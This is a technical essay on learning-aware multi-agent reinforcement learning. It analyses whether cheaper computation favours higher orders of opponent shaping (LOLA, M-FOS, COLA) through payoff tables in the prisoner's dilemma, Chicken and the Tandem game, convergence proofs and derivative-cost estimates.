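| Mohlin, Travelers' Dilemma with hidden levels | The lowest possible claim | Depth can rise until players reach that claim |
| Devaine and colleagues, hide and seek | Nothing below the highest level simulated | A charge could hold depth down, and removing it would let depth rise |
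| Devaine and colleagues, battle of the sexes | No benefit above level 2 | No rise above level 2 |
| Saponara and colleagues, centipede game | Errors that accumulate | A small rise, if computation also reduces errors |
| Robalino and Robson, new games | The pace of change and the length of the tree | None if the cost is already small |

The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about evolutionary models. It holds only in models where being one level ahead is still an advantage after the rest of the population has caught up. This happens most easily when one player's gain is another's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek, or when players can always make a slightly lower claim. Where players mainly need to coordinate, or where a simple rule already leads to the right action, the benefit of another level disappears, and lowering the cost of reasoning can't restore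 it.

Novelty favours sophistication in Robalino and Robson's model because it makes it harder for a simple rule to keep up. Franke and Galeazzi's players also face a new game every time, and theirs is the only model here in which depth of reasoning seems likely to increase endlessly. Their evidence is a simulation with utility maximisers, though, and regret minimisers stop the increase in the same simulation. None of these models proves that every additional level is beneficial when reasoning is free. They also leave out agents that deliberately steer what a particular opponent learns, so they can't settle whether gₙ stays positive at higher orders of learning awareness.

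## Whether a higher order pays when computation is free

If computation is free, an agent of order n + 1 invades a population of order n whenever gₙ is positive. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, g₀ is positive but g₁ is negative, so the population moves from order 0 to order 1 and no further, even when deeper awareness is free. Later work found a learner that exploits LOLA by following its opponent's learning for longer, without nesting any further assumptions.

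### Payoffs for orders 0, 1 and 2

Foerster and colleagues used the iterated prisoner's dilemma because its returns have an exact formula, so the agents could compute their gradients exactly, without sampling noise. The step size δ was 0.5. The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent named in each row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive (order 0)** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
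| **LOLA (order 1)** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Order 2** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

Suppose LOLA costs c more per round than naive learning, and let x be the share of LOLA agents in a population that otherwise consists of naive learners. The average payoffs are

LOLA: −1.28(1 − x) − 1.04x − c

Naive: −1.99(1 − x) − 1.54x

LOLA's advantage is the difference between them, 0.71 − 0.21x − c. When LOLA agents are rare, x is close to 0, so they invade if c is below 0.71. When they are almost the whole population, x is close to 1, and naive learners invade if c is above 0.50. Between these two values each type invades the other, and the population settles at a LOLA share of

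x = (0.71 − c) / 0.21

LOLA's share is 29% at a cost of 0.65 and 76% at a cost of 0.55. Within this range, cheaper computation leads to more learning awareness, as the argument from cheap computation predicts. Below 0.50, LOLA has already taken over, so reducing the cost further has no effect. That threshold is high, at half of what each player gains when a pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

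An order-2 agent in a LOLA population earns −1.17, while the LOLA agents around it earn −1.04 with each other. So g₁ is −0.13, and the order-2 agent's share of the population shrinks even if its computation is free. It would need a subsidy of more than 0.13 a round to spread. On these numbers, cheap computation moves a population from order 0 to order 1 but not beyond.

The order-2 agent correctly expects its opponent to use LOLA, so a mistaken model of the opponent can't explain this loss. The LOLA agent wrongly expects a naive learner, yet it earns slightly more (−1.14 versus −1.17). Most of the order-2 agent's loss comes from a worse outcome for both players, whose average payoff is −1.155, compared with −1.04 for two LOLA agents. Against a naive learner, the order-2 agent has the wrong model and earns 0.18 less than a LOLA agent does.

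### How much the experiment can settle

These results come from one game and one step size, without error bars. Other experiments support the results for the move from order 0 to order 1. The payoffs Lu and colleagues measured with a step size of 1 give values of 0.68 and 0.43 for the two cost thresholds, close to the originals. Lee and colleagues reproduced the payoffs of naive pairs and LOLA pairs almost exactly.

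The payoff of order 2 against LOLA has no comparable check. Foerster and colleagues found that the payoffs of LOLA pairs had a standard deviation of 0.19 across a separate set of 50 training runs, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. A gap of 0.13 would probably not be due to chance if the order-2 figures also averaged 50 runs, but Foerster and colleagues do not report how many runs they used for those figures.

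The missing payoff, which is what order-2 agents earn against each other, matters more. Call it s. LOLA earns more than order 2 against naive learners and against LOLA agents, so order 2 can have an advantage only against other order-2 agents. If s is below −1.14, which is what LOLA earns against order 2, LOLA earns more against every type, and order 2 dies out from any starting mixture. If s is above −1.14, a population already at order 2 can resist rare LOLA agents.

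Even then, order 2 would have trouble getting established. Two equally successful players can earn at most −1 each, so s can't exceed −1. At that value, order 2 would earn more than LOLA only if it made up more than 48% of a population the two shared. A few experimental agents could not start the takeover, but a developer might if it switched a large fleet to order 2 all at once.

Willi and colleagues provide some evidence about s by testing learners at different look-ahead rates (the step size an agent assumes for its opponent). At a rate of 0.03, higher-order LOLA agents learned to defect against each other, but so did every other kind of learner tested. At a rate of 1, the higher-order agents did badly because the recursion itself made their updates diverge, while ordinary LOLA agents found tit-for-tat. A high value of s therefore looks unlikely. The original experiment used a rate between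 these two, and whether an order-2 population would be stable at that rate remains unknown.

### A learner that exploits LOLA

Foerster and colleagues concluded only that LOLA might be stable among learning rules that follow local gradients. They wanted later work to test LOLA against opponents that use global search, which tries widely different policies instead of improving one in small steps. Lu and colleagues ran a test of this kind with M-FOS, the method that learns how to influence an opponent over 100 updates, and reported that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA. M-FOS averaged −0.73 a round, while LOLA averaged −2.09, a worse score than mutual defection gives.

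They trained one version of M-FOS with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that follows estimated gradients, and another with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best of 2,048 candidates and varies it at random. They reported the better result for each opponent. The table shows each learner's payoff, with the opponent's payoff in brackets. M-MAML, a comparison method, also optimises over 100 updates, but it can set only its starting policy and then learns by ordinary gradient steps.

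| | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS, genetic algorithm** | −0.745 (−1.69) | −0.73 (−2.09) |
| **M-FOS, PPO** | −0.51 (−2.14) | −1.03 (−1.02) |
| **M-MAML** | −1.25 (−1.28) | −1.15 (−1.04) |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 (−1.52) | −1.09 (−1.09) |

Only the genetic algorithm found the exploit. The PPO version cooperated with LOLA almost completely and scored 0.01 less than LOLA did. Khan and colleagues saw a similar difference in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. Against naive learners, M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode when they trained it with an evolutionary method and 7.42 when they used reinforcement learning. Cheaper computation could therefore help an agent exploit LOLA by allowing a wider search, even though it doesn't make order 2 worthwhile.

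In the invasion calculation, an M-FOS agent earns −0.73 in a LOLA population, where LOLA agents earn −1.09 with each other, so it has an advantage of 0.36. LOLA could not reinvade, because a LOLA agent earns −2.09 against M-FOS agents, while two M-FOS agents that train together earn −1.01 each. But these figures come from agents trained separately for each kind of opponent. An agent in a mixed population would have to recognise its opponent and switch to the right behaviour, and the experiment did not test that.

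The choice of training partners can reverse the result. In a tournament by Lee and colleagues, where each agent scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners beat LOLA by 1.66 to 1.53. This version of LOLA had to infer its opponent's policy from the opponent's actions. The self-play scores imply that LOLA agents scored at least 1.8 with each other, while these M-FOS agents scored close to 1. M-FOS would therefore fail to invade a LOLA population, while LOLA would invade a population of these M-FOS agents even though it lost the direct match.

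### Why a longer view can pay where more nesting does not

Higher-order LOLA still looks only one opponent update ahead. Steering an opponent often means giving up some reward now and recovering it over many later rounds. An agent that looks only one update ahead can predict that update perfectly and still calculate that steering isn't worthwhile.

As an example, take the simplified game used earlier to explain LOLA, in which a naive opponent cooperates at rate r. An agent that always defects earns −2 + 2r a round, and an agent that plays tit-for-tat earns −2 + r. The opponent raises r after an episode of tit-for-tat and lowers it after an episode of defection. Suppose r starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.1 after each episode.

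| Episode | r if the agent defects | Payoff | r if it plays tit-for-tat | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

An agent that looks one update ahead compares −1.2 with −1.4 and defects. Tit-for-tat has the higher total only from the fifth episode onwards. A second nested assumption wouldn't help, because the opponent is naive and the order-1 prediction is already correct.

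An agent that can change its policy freely does better still. Once r reaches 1, it can defect for one episode, which earns it 0 and lowers r to 0.9. It then plays tit-for-tat for one episode, which earns it −1.1 and brings r back to 1. Repeating this cycle gives it an average of −0.55, while the opponent averages −2.05. M-FOS behaved similarly against a naive learner in the full game, with similar payoffs.

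The cycle needs both a long view and the freedom to make sudden changes. M-MAML has the long view, but after choosing its starting policy it can only follow its gradient. It did only slightly better than LOLA against naive learners, and its score of −1.15 against LOLA is too low to invade a LOLA population. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) describes M-FOS as derailing naive and LOLA learners with arbitrarily fast policy changes, so M-FOS's success against LOLA does not isolate the value of a longer view.

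Cooijmans and colleagues designed a learner that looks far ahead but still changes its policy gradually. Let x stand for both agents' current policies and V(x) for an agent's return from them. The agent climbs the gradient of a "meta-value" W, which also counts the returns from future policies:

W(x) = V(x) + γW(x′)

Here x′ is the pair of policies after both agents have updated, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0, the agent is a naive learner. Raising γ makes it look further ahead without adding another order. When both agents learn this way, each correctly assumes that the other does too, so the equation needs no hierarchy of assumptions. It also accounts for the agent's own future updates, whereas LOLA at any order accounts only for the opponent's. In matrix-game tournaments, this learner extorted opponents in the prisoner's dilemma and exploited their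 learning in matching pennies, so exploitation does not require sudden policy changes.

An agent that takes a long view can exploit even an opponent that adapts immediately. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute the best response before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned something close to zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that fixes a linear relation between the two players' payoffs in the extortioner's favour. The opponent's best response is to cooperate, even though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. The opponent could do better by refusing to cooperate until the extortioner changed its policy, but it would have to take a longer view too.

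Whether selection favours such patience depends on when payoffs are compared. Selfish learning is usually unstable when selection acts on long-run payoffs, but McAvoy and colleagues found that it had the advantage when learning rules competed on about the same timescale as players updated their strategies. Under slower competition, a rule that balances total payoff against fairness could invade. Starting from mutual defection, a learner using that rule sometimes cooperates even though this lowers its own payoff, which lets it reward a selfish partner for cooperating. In the worked example above, a comparison after three episodes would favour the defector and a comparison after six would favour tit-for-tat.

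### Conflict, brinkmanship and common interests

Both players in the prisoner's dilemma can gain from changing how the other learns, but in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. Two agents of the same type average zero once they have played both roles equally often, so a newcomer invades exactly when it beats the incumbents. The order-2 agent loses in the prisoner's dilemma by making the outcome worse for everyone, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. Zero-sum games therefore favour escalation to higher orders, which fits the result that deeper players kept winning at hide and seek.

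In zero-sum games, adding another order also stops helping once a population plays the equilibrium, because a player at equilibrium can't lose on average to any opponent, however deep. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium is to choose heads half the time, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA pairs reached it in 98.8% of cases, while naive pairs never did.

An agent that takes a longer view can still earn more before its opponent reaches equilibrium. In the matching-pennies experiments of Lu and colleagues, LOLA earned only 0.02 a round against a naive learner because it moved towards equilibrium. M-FOS earned 0.20 against the naive learner by repeatedly drawing it into exploitable positions, and 0.19 against LOLA. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) also found that an agent trained for long-run influence earned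 more than short-sighted methods in this game.

In Chicken, a population may not even reach order 1 when computation is free. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0; if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither swerves, each gets −100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner by committing early to driving straight. Naive pairs earned about 0, so LOLA can invade a naive population. But LOLA pairs often crashed and averaged −85.96, while naive learners earned −0.97 against LOLA. With free computation, LOLA and naive learners therefore earn the same on average when only 1.1% of the population uses LOLA.

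This result depends on the details of the learning rule. Willi and colleagues found that the Taylor-expansion version of LOLA crashed in Chicken, while exact LOLA and higher-order LOLA swerved at high look-ahead rates. Early commitment also helped LOLA against M-FOS. When M-FOS had to start with a random policy, it scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, it scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

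When players have identical payoffs, a partner that improves its own return also improves the other's. A shaper then has no conflict to exploit, although it may help the pair find a better equilibrium or find one sooner. Kim and colleagues reported that pairs trained for long-run influence reached better final outcomes in a cooperative game. But both partners share that benefit, so the deeper agent gains little advantage over a simpler one. The stag hunt is close to this case because both players do best by hunting the stag together, which earns them 4 points each. When Lee and colleagues paired M-FOS with a naive learner in the stag hunt, M-FOS earned 3.93 and the naive learner earned 3.94.

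## Whether the orders of learning awareness end in a fixed point

The claim that agents will keep moving to higher orders assumes that each order differs from the last in a way that matters. An order is a rule for updating a policy, and the rules for orders 50 and 51 might be almost identical. An agent would then gain almost nothing by moving from order 50 to 51, even if computation were free. Or the rules might never settle, and a higher order would be different but no better. If the rules do settle, an agent might be able to find the end point without working through the orders in between.

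### The limit of the sequence

Willi and colleagues define infinite-order LOLA as the pair of updates that uₙ and wₙ, the two agents' order-n updates, approach as n grows, if they approach anything. Two update rules f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for every pair of policies,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = α ∇₂[V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)]

In each equation, the left side is the update an agent makes, and the right side is the update it should make if the opponent follows the rule in the other equation. The gradient applies to everything in the square brackets, including the effect of an agent's own policy on the opponent's step, so these agents still shape each other.

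If the sequence converges, its limit is consistent. Let Ψ be the operation that turns the updates of order n, written uₙ, into those of order n + 1. If uₙ approaches a limit u, then Ψ(uₙ) approaches Ψ(u). But Ψ(uₙ) is uₙ₊₁, which also approaches u, so Ψ(u) = u, as the two equations require. The proof by Willi and colleagues also requires the slope of each agent's update with respect to the other's policy to converge, because Ψ takes a gradient through that update.

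If the orders converge, free computation would probably not lead to endless escalation. Once n was large, agents of orders n and n + 1 would make nearly the same updates, so the advantage gₙ over any fixed number of learning steps would shrink towards zero. There would still be infinitely many orders, but agents would have little reason to prefer one high order to another.

### A game with a formula for every order

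The Tandem game is simple enough to work out each order by hand. Two players choose numbers x and y, and their returns are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)² and V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Each player benefits from raising its own number, but a large sum s = x + y lowers both players' payoffs. Players with equal numbers do best at s = 0.5, where each gets 0.25. Naive learners raise their numbers until s = 1, where each gets 0.

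At every order, both players' updates have the form aₙ + bₙs. Putting this into the recursion gives

bₙ₊₁ = −2α(1 + bₙ)²

aₙ₊₁ = 2α[1 − (1 + bₙ)aₙ]

with both values starting at zero for the opponent that doesn't move. With a look-ahead rate α of 0.1, pairs of equal order and with equal numbers end up as follows:

| Order of both players | Update to own number | Sum at which they stop | Return to each |
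|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.200 − 0.200s | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.168 − 0.128s | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.171 − 0.152s | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.171 − 0.144s | 1.19 | −0.23 |
| Limit | 0.171 − 0.146s | 1.17 | −0.20 |

A LOLA player raises its number because it expects a naive opponent to back down. When two LOLA players meet, both raise their numbers and both lose. An order-2 player expects a LOLA opponent, which backs down less readily, so it raises its number less. As the order increases, the updates alternate around the limit, and each change in the slope bₙ is about a third as large as the one before. By order 3, the slope is within 2% of its final value.

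The same formulas describe games between players of different orders. The sum settles between the two players' stopping points, so the player with the higher stopping point keeps raising its number while the other keeps lowering its own. LOLA has the highest stopping point, so it exploits every other order, including the infinite one, which predicts only its own kind correctly. A rare order-2 player in a LOLA population therefore loses more with each step, even if its computation is free. Order 3 exploits order 2 but loses to order 1. The size of these gains means little because the numbers in this game can grow without bound. But their direction shows that an agent can be closer to the limit and still lose to a shallower one.

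### Why the look-ahead rate matters

At higher look-ahead rates the orders don't converge. When α is 0.5, the recursion alternates between two updates. Every odd order adds 1 to the player's number whatever the sum is, and every even order from 2 upwards subtracts the whole sum from it. When α is 1, each player expects the other to subtract 2 for every 1 it adds to its own number. A player therefore expects the sum to fall when it raises its number, so each order raises the number by more than the order below. If the sum starts at zero, the updates are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on.

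In this game, differences between neighbouring orders shrink when the learning rate α is below 3/8 and persist or grow when it is above. This is because a small change in bₙ changes bₙ₊₁ by −4α(1 + bₙ) times as much, and near the limit this factor has magnitude below 1 only when α is below 3/8. The threshold is different in other games, where the factor depends on how sharply the returns curve.

Willi and colleagues measured the inconsistency of each order as the squared difference between the two sides of the equations, averaged over 1,000 random positions:

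| Look-ahead rate | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 |

Inconsistency falls steadily at 0.3 and no longer does at 0.5, as the dividing line of 3/8 implies. (The middle column may be mislabelled. At a rate of 1, their own formula for the updates gives 512 for order 2 and 2,048 for order 3.)

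In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, whether the orders converged also depended on the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.03, where every learner defected, they converged, with inconsistency falling from 0.002 at order 1 to 0.00000009 at order 4. At a rate of 1, where LOLA found tit-for-tat, they diverged, and inconsistency was 381 at order 4. Cheaper computation lets an agent calculate more orders, but it doesn't change the size of the opponent's learning step, which the look-ahead rate is supposed to match.

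### Anticipating without steering

The sequence behaves better if agents predict each other's updates without trying to influence them. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this version. Each agent responds to the policies the others will have after their updates, but ignores its own effect on those updates. With n agents, they prove that the sequence converges to a consistent limit if the learning rate is below

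1 / (L(n − 1))

where L limits how fast one agent's gradient can change as the others' policies change. In the Tandem game L is 2, so two agents need a rate below 1/2, a looser requirement than the 3/8 for shapers. Larger groups need smaller steps. Eleven agents need a learning rate ten times lower than two agents do, if L stays the same. Reddi and colleagues found that a few rounds of this recursion helped teams coordinate in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated robot control.

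These agents stop at s = 1 in the Tandem game, as naive learners do. An algorithm called competitive gradient descent reaches the limit of this kind of anticipation with a single formula, and its inventors believed that the formula also covered the higher orders of LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that it doesn't, because it leaves out the shaping. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, it converged to mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate. Nested prediction alone therefore has a well-behaved end point, but agents that reach it may still fail to cooperate.

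### Solving the equations directly

Willi and colleagues also proposed a method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, that looks for consistent shapers without computing one order after another. It represents the unknown update rules f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks. It samples pairs of policies at random, measures the gap between the two sides of the consistency equations and adjusts the networks to reduce it. Players then use the trained networks to update their policies. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas the recursion needs higher derivatives with every order, so high orders take a lot of computation.

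In the Tandem game, COLA reduced inconsistency to about 10⁻¹⁴ at every rate tested, including those at which the recursion diverged. Where the recursion converged, COLA found nearly the same updates. COLA was less exact in the prisoner's dilemma. At a look-ahead rate of 1, its inconsistency was 1.06, far below the 381 for order 4. At a rate of 0.03, its inconsistency was 0.16, higher than that of ordinary LOLA.

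Consistency sometimes improved the outcome. In one test, a player offers to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour, and the other player can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. COLA was the only method that reliably learned the equal split at a high look-ahead rate, though every method learned the unequal one at low rates.

More than one pair of rules can be consistent. In the Tandem game with α = 1, the equations are satisfied if both players use the update 1 − s/2, or if both use −2 − 2s. At s = 1, the first rule raises each player's number by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 4. Two agents could therefore solve the equations correctly and still mispredict each other because they found different solutions. COLA's training runs usually arrived at similar rules, but the equations do not guarantee this. Willi and colleagues also do not prove that a solution exists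 in every game.

Consistent agents can also leave positions that would be stable for naive learners. In the Tandem game, any pair of numbers that sum to 1 is a stable fixed point, meaning that naive learners stay there and return after a small disturbance. LOLA agents move away from it. Willi and colleagues showed that consistent agents can too, which disproved the suspicion that LOLA agents do so because of their wrong assumption about each other. In the worked example, the infinite-order pair moves from a sum of 1 to 1.17, and each player's return falls from 0 to −0.20. Each agent correctly predicts the other's step but still pushes as if the other will give way, which Willi and colleagues call arrogance.

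Unlike ordinary LOLA, COLA did not find proper tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. At a high look-ahead rate, it learned a noisier strategy that resembled tit-for-tat and earned close to the best possible total.

### Agents that predict themselves

While COLA's agents are consistent about a single learning step, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that are consistent about everything the others will ever do. Each agent has a predictor that forecasts both its observations and its own actions, so the agent models itself as part of the world. The predictor gives some weight to every world that a suitable program could generate, with more weight for simpler programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The agent plans by using the predictor to forecast what would follow from each action.

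A Bayesian predictor of this kind eventually makes accurate forecasts if it gives the true world some weight from the start, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet when the world contains another agent of the same kind. Suppose agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its list of hypotheses. This changes agent 1's forecasts and therefore its own best policy, which may now be missing from agent 2's list. If agent 2 adds it, agent 2's policy changes too, and so on. This is the same regress as in learning awareness. To avoid it, the set of possible worlds must already include agents that reason about that same set.

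Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions such as "Is this program more likely than not to output 1?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. If its answers were always fixed, a program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicted. The oracle avoids this problem by answering at random, with equal chances of yes and no. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is false. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that random answers of this kind can make an oracle consistent for all programs at once.

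Meulemans and colleagues prove that a similar oracle exists for questions about their own predictor's forecasts. Agents that use it come to predict one another accurately, and the researchers describe them as having infinite-order theory of mind. The oracle's answers already account for the whole regress of "I expect you to expect me", so these agents don't work through it one step at a time, and explicit level-k reasoning would be redundant for them. Such reasoning could help an imperfect predictor, such as a neural network, get closer to the ideal forecast, but only through extra computation, since it would add no new information about the opponent. On this account, extra depth makes up for a predictor's mistakes, so it helps less as the predictor improves.

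Accurate prediction does not ensure good results, even for ideal agents. An agent learns to predict what happens under the policies that everyone actually follows. It may still believe that any departure from its own policy would be disastrous, and it won't find out whether that is true unless it departs.

The ideal agents are incomputable, so no program could run them on hardware of any speed. A practical version would have to approximate both the predictor and the Bayesian updating, and it would probably lose the grain of truth on which the proofs depend. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would survive. They also assume that all agents consult the same oracle. This avoids COLA's problem of several consistent solutions, but only because the oracle gives every agent the same one in advance. Separately developed AI agents would have no shared oracle and would need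 another way to form matching expectations.

### Learning awareness from varied opponents

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma without giving them any model of how an opponent learns. They added 2 to each of the payoffs used earlier, so mutual cooperation earned 1 a round and mutual defection earned 0. Every game lasted 100 rounds. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy that remembered only the previous round and whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The network received no label for its opponent's type, so it had to infer the type from the moves.

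Weis and colleagues tried two training methods: a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. To choose a move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choices slightly towards the actions that turn out better in the simulation. With both methods, the learning networks ended up cooperating with each other, on average over ten runs.

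Their explanation follows *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which found that groups of naive and learning-aware agents can learn to cooperate through extortion. An agent that meets naive learners has a reason to give up plain defection and extort them instead. When it meets other extortioners, which it can't exploit in the same way, it has a reason to move on to cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested whether their networks followed the same path by training PPI agents in separate stages:

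1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it used the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms, and earned about 0.9 a round.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts to extort the other made the other more cooperative within a game. Training then reinforced the change, and the pair moved towards full cooperation.

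In the mixed training, all of this happens at once. Games against fixed strategies keep the networks adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and as they extort each other, they come to cooperate.

The staged experiment was less reliable with A2C. The extortioner in the second stage did better, earning about 1.25 a round, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation. But in the third stage, pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation and then, in some of the five runs, fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Extortion therefore does not always lead to cooperation, even in a simple game.

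Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the networks trained only against each other. Without varied opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, so an extortioner had nothing to exploit. In the other, the networks still faced varied opponents but received the opponent's identity at the start, either as the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or as a signal that the opponent was another learner. They had more information about their opponents than the networks that learned to cooperate, and no longer had to infer whom they were facing.

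It is hard to say what order of learning awareness the successful networks have, since they are naive learners within a game and shapers across games. Nobody specified how many assumptions they should nest, and their design has no setting that would raise the number by one. More computation could allow larger networks, longer games or more opponents, but none of these is the step from order n to order n + 1 that the argument from cheap computation depends on.

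Weis and colleagues also analyse where PPI training can settle. Each network learns to predict games that the networks' own policies generate, so better predictions change its policy, which in turn changes the games. Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium as a point where every network is the best available predictor of the games it helps to produce. This resembles the consistency that Willi and colleagues looked for, except that the networks would reach it through training on experience. Weis and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, an equilibrium exists if agents can randomise over networks, and a weaker, local kind exists without randomisation. The proofs don't show that training will reach either kind of equilibrium, or that agents will cooperate at one.

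The experiments cover only one two-player game, and Weis and colleagues did not test whether another learner could invade a population of their cooperating networks. They expect the result to carry over to large language models, which also adapt to their context and train on very varied material. If it does, such models could become learning-aware as a by-product of ordinary training. The depth of their awareness would then depend on their training partners, and developers would not have to spend compute on each order separately.

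## What deeper awareness costs in computation, and what falling prices change

The networks that Weis and colleagues trained became learning-aware without separate work for each order. An agent that nests its assumptions explicitly needs extra work for each one. The argument from cheap computation assumes that this work is mainly computation and that its cost is falling towards zero. Some methods need a hundred times as much work for each extra order, others need about twice as much, and a few need no extra work.

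### Nested gradients

An order-n agent needs derivatives of order n + 1, so each order adds another differentiation. Programs usually compute derivatives by automatic differentiation. The software records every elementary operation in a calculation, then applies the chain rule to each one in reverse order. One backward pass gives the gradient for all parameters and roughly doubles the length of the calculation. A second derivative needs a backward pass through this longer calculation, which doubles the length again. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, with k nested passes, computation grows as 2ᵏ and memory as 2ᵏ⁻¹.

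The same doubling gives a rough price list for higher-order LOLA. To find its update, an agent first works out the opponent's update at the order below, then evaluates its own return at the resulting policies, then differentiates the whole calculation. Let Eₙ be the work for one order-n update, measured in evaluations of the return. Then

Eₙ = 2(1 + Eₙ₋₁), with E₋₁ = 0

A naive update takes 2 evaluations, a LOLA update 6, an order-2 update 14, an order-3 update 30 and an order-10 update 4,094. These counts assume that differentiating a calculation doubles its length, which is an idealisation. If it quadrupled the length, an order-2 update would take 84 evaluations and an order-10 update about 5.6 million.

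More parameters mainly increase the computation needed for each evaluation. An agent with 1,000 parameters has a billion third derivatives, but the recursion never has to compute them all, because each order requires only the gradient of a single number, the return.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy is five probabilities and the return has an exact formula, even 4,094 evaluations are a trivial amount of work for a modern computer. Computation therefore can't explain why the order-2 agent of Foerster and colleagues gained nothing against LOLA. In a large neural network, a single evaluation can be expensive, and doubling the work for each order would soon become a serious charge. (The agent would also need enough games to estimate its return, which is a separate cost.)

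Better algorithms can change how fast computation grows as awareness deepens. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) considers forward-mode differentiation, which calculates derivatives alongside the original calculation instead of working backwards. Nesting it naively slows the calculation substantially at the second and third derivatives and makes it prohibitively slow by the fifth. An alternative, Taylor mode, shares work between the lower and higher derivatives, so the first K derivatives together take at most about K² units of computation. Order 10 needs derivatives up to the eleventh, which take at most about 121 units this way instead of 2,048, ignoring constant factors.

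LOLA would not get the full reduction in computation, because basic Taylor mode follows a single direction through parameter space, whereas LOLA's recursion mixes derivatives for both players. Shi and colleagues extend Taylor mode to mixed derivatives, but in the worst case a derivative of order k needs a series of length k(k + 1)/2. Squaring that length gives 4,356 units for the eleventh derivative, which is more than nesting needs. The method would start to need less computation than nesting at about the fourteenth derivative. Both works deal with differential equations, not games, so the reduction for opponent shaping is a guess.

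### Models inside models

The computation required can grow much faster when an agent plans over several rounds and doesn't know what the other agent believes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) illustrates this with two agents facing two doors, one of which hides a tiger. An agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. The tiger may move whenever either agent opens a door, so each agent benefits from predicting what the other will do.

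An agent's belief about the tiger is a single number, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. A second agent that models the first needs a probability distribution over that number, and a third that models the second needs a distribution over such distributions. In this framework, these problems are called interactive POMDPs, after the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of planning with incomplete information.

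The benefit of modelling another agent's beliefs depends on how many steps are left. In the tiger game, with one step to go, an agent that modelled the other's beliefs did no better than one that treated the other as random noise. With two steps to go, it did better, but only because it accounted for how many steps the other agent had left. With three steps to go, tracking the other's beliefs began to help.

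Practical methods replace each distribution with a sample of possible models. According to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), with K other agents, N samples at each level and l levels of nesting, the planner may have to solve on the order of (KN)ˡ models, because every sampled model contains samples of its own. With one other agent and 100 samples, that means 100 models at level 1, 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3. Sampling takes far less work than exact planning, but deep nesting remains intractable.

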